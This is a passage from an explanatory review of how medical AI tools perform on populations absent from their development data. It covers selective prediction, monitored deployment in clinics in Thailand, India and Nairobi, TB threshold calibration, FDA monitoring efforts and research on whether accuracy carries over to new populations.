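The most detailed guidance on missing groups is STANDING Together, a set of 29 recommendations published by Alderman and colleagues. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to it. Under the first part, people who compile datasets should describe who is in the data, how they categorised people, and which groups are missing or poorly represented. Under the second part, people who use the data to build or test a system should identify the groups at risk of worse performance, report results for those groups, and explain what they will do about any gaps.

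The recommendations from Alderman and colleagues are voluntary, and are meant to prompt questions rather than serve as a checklist. They also ask readers to treat missing information about a dataset's limits as a limitation. By that standard, the entry above that reports only an average would count against the system, because it doesn't show who was left out.

### Withholding predictions from unfamiliar patients

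A written limit works only if staff remember it. A developer can also build a limit into the software, so that it gives no prediction for patients unlike those in its development data. A simple version works as follows:

1. Give each development patient an unfamiliarity score. This can come from an autoencoder, as in the Dutch heart-valve study, or from simpler checks, such as how far a patient's age and test results are from the average.
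2. Choose a cutoff, such as the score that 95% of development patients fall below.
3. Score each new patient in the same way before showing any prediction.
4. If the score is above the cutoff, show "no prediction" and the reason, and refer the patient to a clinician.

About 5% of patients at the city hospital would get no prediction. If the share at the farming-county clinic is 20%, that alone is a warning that its patients differ from the hospital's.

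The cutoff trades off errors against coverage, the share of patients who get a prediction. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 patients, ordered from most to least familiar to the system. The system gets 4% of the first 500 wrong, 8% of the next 300, 20% of the next 150 and 40% of the last 50. A doctor handles the patients the system declines and gets 15% of them wrong.

| Patients declined | Coverage | System's errors | Error rate among patients with a prediction | Total errors, including the doctor's |
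|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94 | 9.4% | 94 |
| 50 | 95% | 74 | 7.8% | 81.5 |
| 200 | 80% | 44 | 5.5% | 74 |
| 500 | 50% | 20 | 4.0% | 95 |

The fourth column keeps improving as the system declines more patients, so a developer who reports only that figure can make a poor system look good. The last column is lowest when the system declines 200. Any further patients it declines go to a doctor who gets 15% of them wrong, while the system would get 8% wrong. In general, the system should decline a patient only if whoever takes over is likely to do better.

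Nobody can fill in this table for an absent population, because counting errors requires outcomes. The developer has to hope that the patients unfamiliar to the system are also the ones it gets wrong. In Dam and colleagues' intensive-care study, that was clearly true only of the most unusual 1% of patients. A strict cutoff would have withheld many predictions that were as good as the rest.

Some systems instead decline cases where their confidence is low. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) tested this on five image and text datasets. Average accuracy improved, but the gaps between groups could widen, and for some groups accuracy fell as the system declined more cases. This can happen when a system makes confident mistakes about a group, as models trained on celebrity portraits do with blond men. Declining the least confident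 cases then removes many of the group's correct answers and keeps the mistakes.

### Differences that nobody recorded

An automatic limit can't respond to a difference that isn't in the record. If the intake form has no field for pesticide exposure, an exposed farm worker gets the same unfamiliarity score as an unexposed office worker with the same record. The system then gives both a prediction, even if the farm worker's real risk is three times as high. A stricter cutoff doesn't help, because it excludes both workers or neither.

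A written limit can sometimes work here. The nurse at the clinic probably knows who works on a farm, even if the form doesn't record it. If the card lists pesticide exposure as unknown, she can disregard the score for those patients. The clinic could also ask about exposure on its form and have the software withhold predictions for anyone who answers yes. Both measures depend on someone having thought of pesticides.

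### Declined patients with nowhere else to go

The table above is based on the assumption that a doctor takes over when the system declines a patient. The city hospital might have a cardiologist down the corridor, but in Fredonia, Kansas, the cardiologist comes once a month. The patients least like those in the development data are often missing from it because they had trouble reaching care. The system may therefore decline people who have no one else to turn to, and going without a useful tool may do them more harm than a doubtful prediction would.

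*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes Google's trial in Thailand of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The system rejected photographs that weren't clear enough to grade, which was a sensible precaution. But it rejected 21% of 1,838 images, partly because some clinics had no properly darkened room. Nurses then had to refer those patients to a specialist elsewhere, which for some meant a long journey and time off work. These rejections were for image quality, but patients turned away because the system hadn't been tested on their population would face the same journey.

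A clinic can prepare for this by deciding in advance who will see the declined patients and by recording what happens to them. It should also ask the developer for coverage by group as well as overall. If the 200 patients declined in the example, out of 1,000, are all of the clinic's farm workers, the developer can truthfully report an error rate of 5.5% for a system that gives farm workers no predictions.

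## Using a system under monitoring while evidence accumulates

Under the fifth approach, a clinic starts using the system on patients unlike any in its test data, leaves the decisions to its own staff, and measures how well the system works during use. The case for this is that waiting also harms people. If the nearest specialist is a day's journey away, someone whose illness the system would have detected may go blind or die while researchers plan a proper test. A clinic without a specialist therefore has to compare the system with the care its patients get now, which may be almost none.

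### Use or wait: the choice for 1,000 people

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 people a year who are at risk of a treatable eye disease, and 50 of them have it. Without a tool, staff notice symptoms in 10 of the 50 and refer them to a distant eye clinic, which confirms the disease. A tool that reads photographs of the eye could flag more of the 50. Its sensitivity (the share of ill people it flags) is unknown in this population, but might be 90% or only 50%. Its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) is 80%, so it flags 190 of the 950 healthy people.

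| | No tool | Tool with 90% sensitivity | Tool with 50% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people found | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| Ill people missed | 40 | 5 | 25 |
| Healthy people referred | 0 | 190 | 190 |
| Needless journeys per extra person found | – | 5.4 | 12.7 |

Even at 50% sensitivity, the tool finds 15 people whom the clinic now misses. On these figures, waiting a year for better evidence would leave between 15 and 35 people undiagnosed who would be diagnosed with the tool. The clinic would find fewer people with the tool than without it only if sensitivity fell below 20%.

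Other unknowns can reverse that result. The table assumes that everyone the tool flags travels to the clinic. If only 40% go, a tool with 50% sensitivity finds 10 people, the same as no tool, and 76 healthy people still travel needlessly. The value of a diagnosis matters too. Thirteen needless journeys may be justified to save someone's sight, but not to find a mild condition early. If the eye clinic is already full, 190 healthy people will delay treatment for the ill.

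Staff may also stop using their own judgement. If they refer only the people the tool flags, a tool with 50% sensitivity that misses people at random will miss 5 of the 10 patients they would have referred without it. If they also refer anyone who worries them, the clinic finds all 10 plus half of the other 40, or 30 in all. This is a strong reason to let staff overrule a "healthy" result.

### What the clinic measures

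The clinic needs to keep the same kind of log as in a silent trial, and would ideally run a short trial of that kind first. Monitoring then has five parts:

1. **Input drift.** Each month, someone compares the new patients and photographs with earlier ones, looking at ages, camera settings and the share of unusable images. An absent population differs from the test data on the first day, so the clinic needs two comparisons: one with the developer's test data, to see how unfamiliar its patients are, and one with its own first weeks, to see whether anything has changed since.
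2. **Output drift.** The clinic tracks the share of patients the tool flags. This catches excessive flagging quickly. If specificity fell from 80% to 60%, the tool would flag about 425 people per 1,000 instead of 235. But if sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%, the number would only drop from 235 to 215, which a small clinic would never notice.
3. **Sampled expert review.** A specialist elsewhere grades a random sample of photographs without seeing the tool's answers. The sample has to include patients the tool cleared.
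4. **Outcome follow-up.** The clinic finds out what the eye clinic diagnosed, and whether any of the cleared patients later turned out to be ill.
5. **Thresholds for pausing.** Before launch, the clinic writes down which results will make it stop using the tool, and who can make that decision.

Buyers often don't plan for failures until one occurs. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a healthcare safety nonprofit, urges buyers to settle in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

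### Slow outcomes and unseen mistakes

Only expert review and outcome follow-up measure whether the tool is right, and follow-up can be slow. A specialist can regrade a photograph within days, but a patient whom the tool wrongly clears may not notice any loss of sight for years. The clinic therefore has to rely mainly on the specialist's grades at first and check them against later outcomes.

The easiest outcomes to collect are misleading. The eye clinic examines only the people the tool flags, so routine care produces diagnoses for them but not for the people it clears. Suppose the tool screens 800 people, 40 of whom are ill. At 90% sensitivity, it flags 188 people, and 36 of them (19%) are ill. At 75% sensitivity, it flags 182, and 30 of them (16%) are ill. Chance, or a slightly healthier group of patients, could easily explain that difference. The six additional ill people missed at 75%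 sensitivity don't appear in the eye clinic's records.

### How long a small clinic takes to notice

A clinic that screens 20 people a week, 5% of whom are ill, sees about one case a week. It needs about 40 confirmed cases, or about 40 weeks, to tell 90% sensitivity from 75%. Of 40 ill people, a tool with 90% sensitivity misses four on average, and one with 75% misses ten. The clinic could pause using the tool if it misses at least eight. This rule would pause a tool with 90% sensitivity 4% of the time and one with 75% sensitivity 82% of the time. After only 20 cases, a rule that paused the better tool about as often would catch the worse one just 59% of the time.

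The 40-week estimate also depends on someone checking every patient the tool clears, about 15 a week. If a specialist regrades only a random tenth of them, the expected number of missed cases in the sample over the whole period is 0.4 for the better tool and 1 for the worse one, too few to tell the tools apart. If confirming a case takes six months, the clinic has to wait about 66 weeks for an answer. If the developer updates the software halfway through, the clinic has to start counting again.

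Larger failures show up sooner. If the clinic also pauses the tool when it misses at least four of the first ten cases, it has an 83% chance of pausing a tool with 50% sensitivity within about ten weeks, and only about a 1% chance of pausing one with 90% sensitivity.

The tool may still be worth using despite this delay. Over 40 weeks, the tool with 75% sensitivity misses ten ill people on average, but the clinic would miss 32 without any tool. Slow detection is more worrying where patients already get reasonable care, because a tool that falls short of that care could leave them worse off for most of a year before anyone knew.

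### Retinopathy screening in Thailand and India

Google's tool for diabetic eye disease, which rejected a fifth of photographs in Thai clinics, had earlier done well on stored images. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports a test on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The tool caught 97% of the cases that needed referral, while the programme's human graders caught 74%. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 96% compared with the graders' 98%. But all the images were good enough to grade, so the test couldn't have revealed the problem nurses later had with unusable photographs.

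In India, the tool's developers and Aravind Eye Hospitals kept measuring its performance after launch. The tool had screened more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on random samples drawn about once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023. The final set had one photograph from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites, with 38% of the patients from rural sites. Three American ophthalmologists graded each photograph. Because the samples were random, they included people the tool had cleared.

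The tool identified 97.0% of the severe cases as severe, with a specificity of 96.4%. It rated the other four as moderate, which also leads to referral, so it referred every severe case in the sample. It failed to refer 3.7% of a broader group that included cases of swelling at the centre of the retina. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease since 2019. Some of them would have reached a specialist anyway, so this figure doesn't measure how many people the tool helped.

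This is good evidence for monitored use, with some caveats. The researchers left out photographs on which the three graders couldn't agree, and those were probably the hard ones. The tool rejected 21% of photographs as ungradable, while the graders rejected 13%, and about a third of photographs from people over 60 were ungradable. The tool's training data included images from three sources in Indian hospitals, so Indian patients weren't an absent population. Rural patients may have been closer to being absent, but the sample had only 146 severe cases. If severe disease was equally common everywhere, about 55 of those cases were rural. That is only slightly more than the small clinic would need, even though the sample was drawn over four and a half years from one of the largest programmes of its kind.

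### Local thresholds for tuberculosis X-rays

Tuberculosis programmes have a way to adjust a tool before relying on it. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that programmes could use software instead of a human reader to screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis in people aged 15 and over. The software gives each X-ray a score, and anyone who scores above a threshold gets a laboratory test, usually on sputum. As with Epic's sepsis model, the right threshold varies from place to place, for example because more people in some countries have scars from earlier tuberculosis. WHO therefore published a toolkit for choosing a threshold locally. In outline, a programme does the following:

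1. X-ray a sample of people from the population it plans to screen, and record the software's scores.
2. Give them the laboratory test too, including people with low scores.
3. For each possible threshold, work out how many cases the software would find and how many people would need a laboratory test.
4. Choose the threshold that suits the programme's budget, laboratory capacity and aims.

A hypothetical sample of 1,000 people, 50 of them with tuberculosis, might give these results:

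| Threshold | Cases found | People who need a laboratory test | Tests per case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 48 | 420 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 45 | 235 | 5.2 |
| 70 | 36 | 108 | 3.0 |

If the laboratory can handle 250 tests for every 1,000 people screened, the programme should choose a threshold of 50. A threshold of 70, copied from elsewhere, would have missed 14 of the 50 cases in the sample. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for sensitivity at a threshold of 50 is wide, from about 79% to 96%.

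Changing the threshold can't make the software better at ranking X-rays. If the software ranks local patients badly, every row of the table will look poor, and the programme will learn this before launch. The method suits tuberculosis because a laboratory can confirm most cases within days, but it would be much harder to use for a disease that takes years to appear. *Can artificial intelligence revolutionize healthcare in the Global South* (2025), a review of 24 studies, concludes more generally that health tools trained on data from rich countries need recalibrating before use in poorer ones.

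### An AI consultation tool in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. In January 2025, Penda gave a randomly chosen half of these clinicians a tool called AI Consult, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the notes as the clinician writes them and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red signal before continuing.

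*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. After a one-month introductory period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

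Through monitoring, Penda found a problem that no test of the model could have revealed. The tool also ran silently for clinicians who didn't have access, so Penda could compare alerts in both groups. Its main measure was the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At first this was 35% to 40% in both groups, which meant clinicians with the tool were often ignoring the alerts or not seeing them. Observers in the clinics found that the software was responding too slowly. After Penda sped it up and coached the clinicians, the share fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other.

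Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two of the reports concerned deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the comparison group and couldn't see the red alerts the tool was producing. This death illustrates the harm of withholding a tool, although nobody can know whether the alerts would have saved the patient. The other patient was an infant with low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool but may not have seen its alerts because they weren't displaying reliably yet. This case shows that giving clinicians a tool isn't enough if they can't see its warnings.

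A later randomised trial of 9,691 patients, reported in Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), measured patients' health more carefully. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A Michigan Public news report, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool.

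Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They judged about 92% mostly or fully safe and appropriate, and 4% somewhat or clearly unsafe. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of cases, which limits both its possible benefit and its possible harm.

Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference in treatment failures would take about 139,000 people. A clinic that sees 20 patients a week would need over 130 years to see that many. A small clinic has to monitor errors instead for outcomes this rare, and assume that fewer errors mean healthier patients. Penda is an urban network with good electronic records and its own quality team. Agweyu and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to rural clinics, though they think the tool could help more where the standard of care is lower.

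### US rural funding and the FDA

The US government is about to pay for AI in many places with neither kind of resource. In 2025 Congress created the Rural Health Transformation Program, which gives states $50 billion over five years. KFF Health News' *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* (2026) reviews the states' plans. Many of the proposed tools do paperwork, such as writing up appointments, but others would affect care directly. Mississippi wants algorithms to guide emergency medics on triage and treatment, and North Dakota wants AI to detect early signs of chronic disease.

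The evidence for these uses in rural areas is limited. Few of the 26 studies that Brown and Davis found analysed how the tools worked in practice or what happened to patients. The programme could produce some of the missing evidence, but the federal agency that runs it has no AI-specific reporting requirements. The agency is preparing a general form on progress and outcomes. Many states' applications mention tracking only how widely clinics adopt the tools. Vermont's funding for AI note-taking, for example, requires organisations to report how many clinicians and patients it serves, but not how much time it saves.

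Connecticut plans to do better by tracking how often patient-monitoring devices trigger accurate alerts. But this measure has the same gap as the eye clinic's records, because it doesn't count emergencies for which no alert sounded. Several states also plan to fund groups that will help rural clinics choose or monitor tools. Those groups could arrange the checks on cleared patients that a single clinic can't arrange itself.

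The FDA accepts that tests before launch aren't enough, but so far it has mostly asked questions. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency wrote that retrospective tests and static benchmarks "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked how companies and hospitals detect drift and what triggers a closer look, and stressed that the document was not guidance. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, in which it also asked about monitoring after launch. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that the paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is on the agency's list of guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

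On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, writes that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of their data and publish the results. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that of 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised, only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. Whether ECRI's monitoring helps absent populations depends on which hospitals join. If they are mostly large academic centres, the monitoring data will leave out the same people as the test data did.

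### Patients as test subjects

Critics object that monitored use turns people with the least access to care into test subjects. Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal agency in charge of the rural programme, has called AI avatars the best way to help some rural communities. Carrie Henning-Smith, who co-directs a rural health research centre at the University of Minnesota, responded in Michigan Public's *Dr. Oz pushes AI avatars as a fix for rural health care* (2026): "I don't like the idea of rural populations being treated as guinea pigs." She also fears a two-tier system in which people with money see a doctor and everyone else gets software.

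The usual argument that a doubtful tool is better than nothing holds in the example of 1,000 people, but only because the clinic had no specialist of its own and could refer people to one elsewhere. The argument is weak if a government could have spent the same money on a visiting specialist, or if the tool gives officials a reason to stop looking for one. It also doesn't justify skipping the monitoring. If nobody checks the patients whom the tool clears, they bear the risk of its mistakes without providing any evidence of how well it works.

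Supporters of supervised use therefore attach conditions. Gundlapalli, in a policy paper on underserved communities, asks for human oversight of high-stakes uses unless testing justifies more autonomy, enforceable rules on consent, ways for the community to give feedback, and a clear statement of who is accountable for failures. Given the arithmetic above, two more conditions seem warranted: staff must remain free to refer patients whom the tool clears, and whoever funds the tool should also pay for follow-up, including patients' travel to the specialist.

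The Nairobi studies show that some of these conditions are practical. Both had ethical oversight and a system for reporting harm. In the 2025 study, patients agreed to the research use of their data through Penda's general consent form, but nobody asked them for separate consent to the study. In the later trial, research assistants asked each patient for written consent before the consultation. Of 10,913 eligible patients, only 322 (about 3%) declined, so the researchers lost very few participants by asking.

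## Do results on tested populations predict results on untested ones?

The farming-county clinic has no outcomes of its own, but the system it is considering may have good results from a dozen city hospitals. Supporters of the five approaches disagree about how much the clinic can infer from those results. If performance carries over to new populations, every further test on city patients is useful to the county too, and monitored use there is a modest risk. If it doesn't, more good results from the city could make the clinic more confident without giving it better evidence about its own patients.

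Part of the disagreement is about what the results need to predict. Results on tested populations can help a clinic choose between two systems, but they are a much poorer guide to how well the better one will work for its patients. The clinic needs to know that when deciding whether to use any system at all.

### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence that results on tested populations predict results on untested ones comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, tested each on held-out data from the training source and on data from elsewhere, and plotted one accuracy against the other. After the probit transformation, the points often fell close to a straight line. For 162 models that classify satellite images, tested on later images from whichever region each model handled worst, the line accounted for 98% of the variation.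 For 66 models that identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras, tested on photographs from cameras in new places, it accounted for 88%.

The pattern held for both neural networks and older methods such as logistic regression. Training a model for longer, or on more source data, moved it along the same line. So on these datasets, almost anything that improved the source score also improved the score elsewhere.

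However, the models usually did worse on the new data, often much worse. Miller and colleagues show how this can happen with a simple mathematical model, in which a classifier separates two overlapping groups of cases. In the new population, the difference between the groups shrinks to a fraction α of its old size, the noise grows by a factor γ, and the group averages also move in a random direction. If that direction has nothing to do with what the classifier learned, and there are many features, then:

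probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × probit(source accuracy)

Suppose two systems are 95% and 90% accurate on the source population, and the noise stays the same in the new one. If the difference between the groups the systems must tell apart shrinks by a fifth, their accuracies fall to 91% and 85%. If it shrinks by half, they fall to 79% and 74%. The first system remains more accurate in both cases, but you can't tell from the source scores which drop to expect. You could estimate the drop by fitting a line that relates accuracy on the two populations, but as Baek and colleagues point out, that requires labeled examples from the new population.

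In some datasets, there is no linear relationship between a model's accuracy on the source population and its accuracy on a new one. One is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, on which most estimators in ODP-Bench also failed. Models that were 95% accurate at the source hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accurate at a new one. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and these differences affected some models much more than others.

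Chest X-rays fall in between. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) compared 44 models on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and on X-rays from elsewhere. The models' AUCs on the NIH X-rays had a correlation of about 0.8 with their AUCs on collections from Vietnam, Stanford and Boston, but only 0.45 with their AUCs on a collection labelled for pneumonia alone. The NIH score was an average over 14 conditions, so it was a weaker guide to any single one.

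Differences in performance between groups of patients carry over even less reliably. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital. They measured how much more often each model missed disease in one group than in another, first in Boston and then on X-rays from other places. Overall AUCs in Boston and elsewhere were highly correlated in every comparison, but the correlation between gaps varied. For fluid around the lungs, models with a small gap between age groups in Boston also had a small gap elsewhere (a correlation of 0.98). For collapsed lungs, models with a small gap by sex and race in Boston tended to have a larger one elsewhere (−0.50). The correlation was negative for five of the 16 combinations of condition and patient trait, and weak for another three.

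The model that is fairest on a developer's own patients may therefore not be the fairest one for the clinic. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) also reports no strong correlation for accuracy on the worst-served group, although that result comes from only five training runs.

### When to expect the line to break

In Miller and colleagues' mathematical model, the linear relationship between accuracy on the tested population and accuracy on the new one depends on the populations differing in a direction unrelated to what the classifiers learned. The relationship can break down completely if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction.

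The reasons a population is missing from the data can overlap with the clues that models rely on, even though nobody selects the population to make a model fail. The hip-fracture model that Van Calster and colleagues describe relied partly on which scanner took the X-ray and how urgent the order was. A clinic with one old scanner and few specialists differs from the source hospitals in those ways, and its lack of money may also be why it never contributed data.

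*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the line's critics, makes the related argument that the line appears on popular datasets because their new test data don't include the kind of change that makes a shortcut harmful. If so, a strong correlation on those datasets is little evidence about a population where the shortcut fails.

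### A search for cases that break the line

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, went looking for such failures inside datasets that have a line. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train a large number of varied models on the source data and measure each one's accuracy on held-out source cases.
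2. Run every model on every case from the new place, and record which cases it gets right.
3. Choose a subset size, such as 10,000 cases. Give every case a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights little by little so that the correlation between source accuracy and accuracy on the weighted cases becomes as low as possible, while the weights still add up to about 10,000.
4. Check the result on models that the search didn't use.

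A negative correlation means models with better source scores do worse on the chosen cases. The table gives the largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Task | Cases from the new place | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Any abnormality or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
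| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | Tumour in tissue | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | Everyday objects | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | Tumour in tissue | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | Wild animals | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The researchers trained 1,800 models on four chest X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, and tested them on a fifth, from Boston. The correlation was 0.86 across all the Boston images but −0.60 across the 55,000 in the subset.

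A model can do worse on 77% of cases and still do better overall if it gains enough on the rest. Suppose model A is 70% accurate on the 77% and 50% accurate on the rest, while model B is 68% and 80% accurate. B is slightly worse for most patients, but its overall accuracy is 71% and A's is 65%. A correlation of −0.60 doesn't measure the size of the loss, so the better models could be losing two percentage points on the subset or 20.

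### Is the subset a real population?

A search through tens of thousands of labelled images can be expected to find some odd subset. Salaudeen and colleagues ran several checks to address this objection. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Subsets of the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the search hadn't just collected hard or mislabelled cases. The chest X-ray result also held, though more weakly, when the models used for the search and those used for the check had entirely different designs.

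These checks make it unlikely that the pattern is an accident of particular models. They don't show that it would recur in new patients, because the researchers tested new models on the same images. The search produces a list of images, and a clinic can't tell whether its own patients' images would belong on such a list unless someone can describe what the listed images have in common.

The subsets have been described only roughly so far. The chest X-ray subset differed from the full collection in its mix of sexes and races and in its share of patients with devices such as tubes or pacemakers. A category of less common conditions of the lung lining applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of the full collection. These differences are statistically significant, but a doctor couldn't use them to tell which patients belong to the subset. The researchers also asked AI models to describe the subsets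 of ordinary photographs. The models gave phrases such as "extreme weather conditions", but the researchers found the method unreliable.

The paper's summary goes further and says that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with lung-lining conditions or an enlarged central chest. Calculating the correlation for those patients alone gives stronger evidence about that claim than finding somewhat more of them in the subset. MIT LIDS's *Why It's Critical to Move Beyond Overly Aggregated Machine Learning Metrics*, a news article from the researchers' university, says that the best models in one setting were the worst in another. That is true of the selected cases, but the better models still did better across the whole Boston collection.

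OODSelect shows that even when the overall correlation is strong, the order of the models can reverse within large groups. An absent population could be one of these groups, but OODSelect does not show that source scores are misleading for any particular clinic. Testing whether absent populations usually are such groups requires naming the populations before looking at the results.

### How far scores fall

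Reviews of medical models show roughly how much performance drops. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025) reports that the AUCs of intensive care models often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 at external sites. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) gives an example of an AUC falling from 0.93 to 0.85. Only 21 of the 169 studies it reviewed had tested a model at another institution or on an independent dataset, so the drop for the rest is unknown.

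*Accuracy of Using Weight and Length in Children under 24 mo* (2025), a review of models that predict childhood obesity, suggests that drops may vary too much for an average to be useful. On new samples from the same population, AUCs stayed within 0.04 of the original. When the new children differed substantially in their demographics, AUCs ranged from 0.06 higher to 0.20 lower, in ways the reviewers call "difficult to anticipate". Only three studies supplied those figures. For a model with an original AUC of 0.85, that range would be 0.65 to 0.91.

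### AI and clinicians in 171 studies

Even a large drop might be acceptable if the system still did as well as the clinicians it assists. Chen and colleagues looked at this in their review of deployed systems. They used language models to sort 296,499 articles published up to January 2024 and found 510 about systems in real clinical use. They kept the 171 that reported enough about performance and patients, which covered 209,772 patients. Of the 164 studies that gave a location, 62% took place in high-income countries, 33% in upper-middle-income countries, 5% (eight studies) in lower-middle-income countries and none in low-income countries.

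They then compared the accuracy of the systems with that of clinicians on the same cases:

| Patients | AI | Clinicians | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.7% | 77.8% | < 0.001 |
| Same country or city as the system's development | 82.9% | 77.3% | < 0.001 |
| Another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | 0.45 |
| Outside China and the United States | 79.5% | 77.6% | 0.23 |
| Black and multiracial patients | 79.7% | 79.2% | 0.93 |
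| Lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% | 0.48 |

Chen and colleagues call this a "performance parity paradox". In unfamiliar places, the systems lose their advantage over clinicians but, in their interpretation, still match them. Chen and colleagues argue that a system that performs like a competent clinician could be very useful where specialists are scarce.

The systems probably did lose their advantage over clinicians outside familiar places. They were 5.6 points better than clinicians in familiar places and 2.2 points worse elsewhere, and a rough calculation from the P values suggests that chance wouldn't easily explain a difference that large. Clinicians scored about the same in both settings, so the cases elsewhere were probably not much harder. But the two figures come from different systems in different studies. Deep-learning systems beat clinicians by more than simpler models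 did, so a different mix of methods could account for part of the change. To measure how much a system's performance drops in a new place, researchers have to test the same system in both settings.

The claim of parity is weaker. A P value of 0.45 means that the data are compatible with no difference, but also with a large one. Calculated back from the P value, the 95% interval for patients in another country or city runs from about 8 points worse than clinicians to 3.5 points better. For lower-middle-income countries, it runs from roughly 20 points worse to 10 points better, and the true interval is wider because there were at most eight studies. To show that a system is about as good as clinicians, researchers have to decide in advance how large a shortfall they would tolerate, say three points, and then show that the whole interval excludes any larger shortfall. Both of these intervals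 include shortfalls larger than three points.

Chen and colleagues also worry that AI might match clinicians in poor countries only because overwork and bad equipment make those clinicians less accurate. Their figures don't support this, since clinicians in lower-middle-income countries had the highest accuracy in the table. But those clinicians may have worked at unusually good hospitals, because a hospital needs staff and money to run such a study.

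The measure and the categories are also crude. Accuracy depends on how common a disease is, so a system that labels everyone healthy is 95% accurate if 5% are ill. Where a study didn't report race, the researchers inferred it from the country. "Another country or city" could also mean another large teaching hospital, so the review contains no direct evidence about rural clinics.

### Models built by AI agents

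AI agents can now build medical prediction models, which makes it easier to run the same comparison many times. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 15 prediction tasks from ten clinical datasets. Each agent had 12 hours and three attempts per task, and could see the training outcomes but not the test outcomes.

Five tasks tested the models on a different hospital, period or group of patients. The researchers compared each score with the score on a matching task without that change. They rescaled the scores so that 0 means no better than an uninformed guess and 1 means perfect, then calculated how much of the score remained after the change.

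| Change | Share of the score that survived |
|---|---|
| Deaths in intensive care, at new hospitals | 99% to 100% |
| Deaths from breast cancer, in a later period | Close to 100% |
| Return of breast cancer or death, in a different group of patients | 97% to 99% for two agents, 85% to 86% for the other two |
| Sepsis, at a new hospital | 41% to 63% |
| Sepsis, at a new hospital that supplied 500 patients for training | 34% to 67% |

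The first row comes close to measuring how much worse a system does on a population that is missing from its training data. Both versions of the task used the same test patients, but only one included other patients from the test hospitals in the training data. In the other, the agents had no data from those hospitals. Leaving the hospitals out made almost no difference.

A likely reason is that the intensive-care data came from 208 American hospitals, so the agents could still learn from many hospitals like the missing ones. For sepsis, they learned from one hospital system and were tested on another. But the sepsis figures may overstate the drop. The comparison score came from patients at both hospital systems, and the second system's patients may be harder to predict. The sepsis score also penalises late and false alarms, so a badly chosen alarm threshold lowers it even if the model ranks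 patients well.

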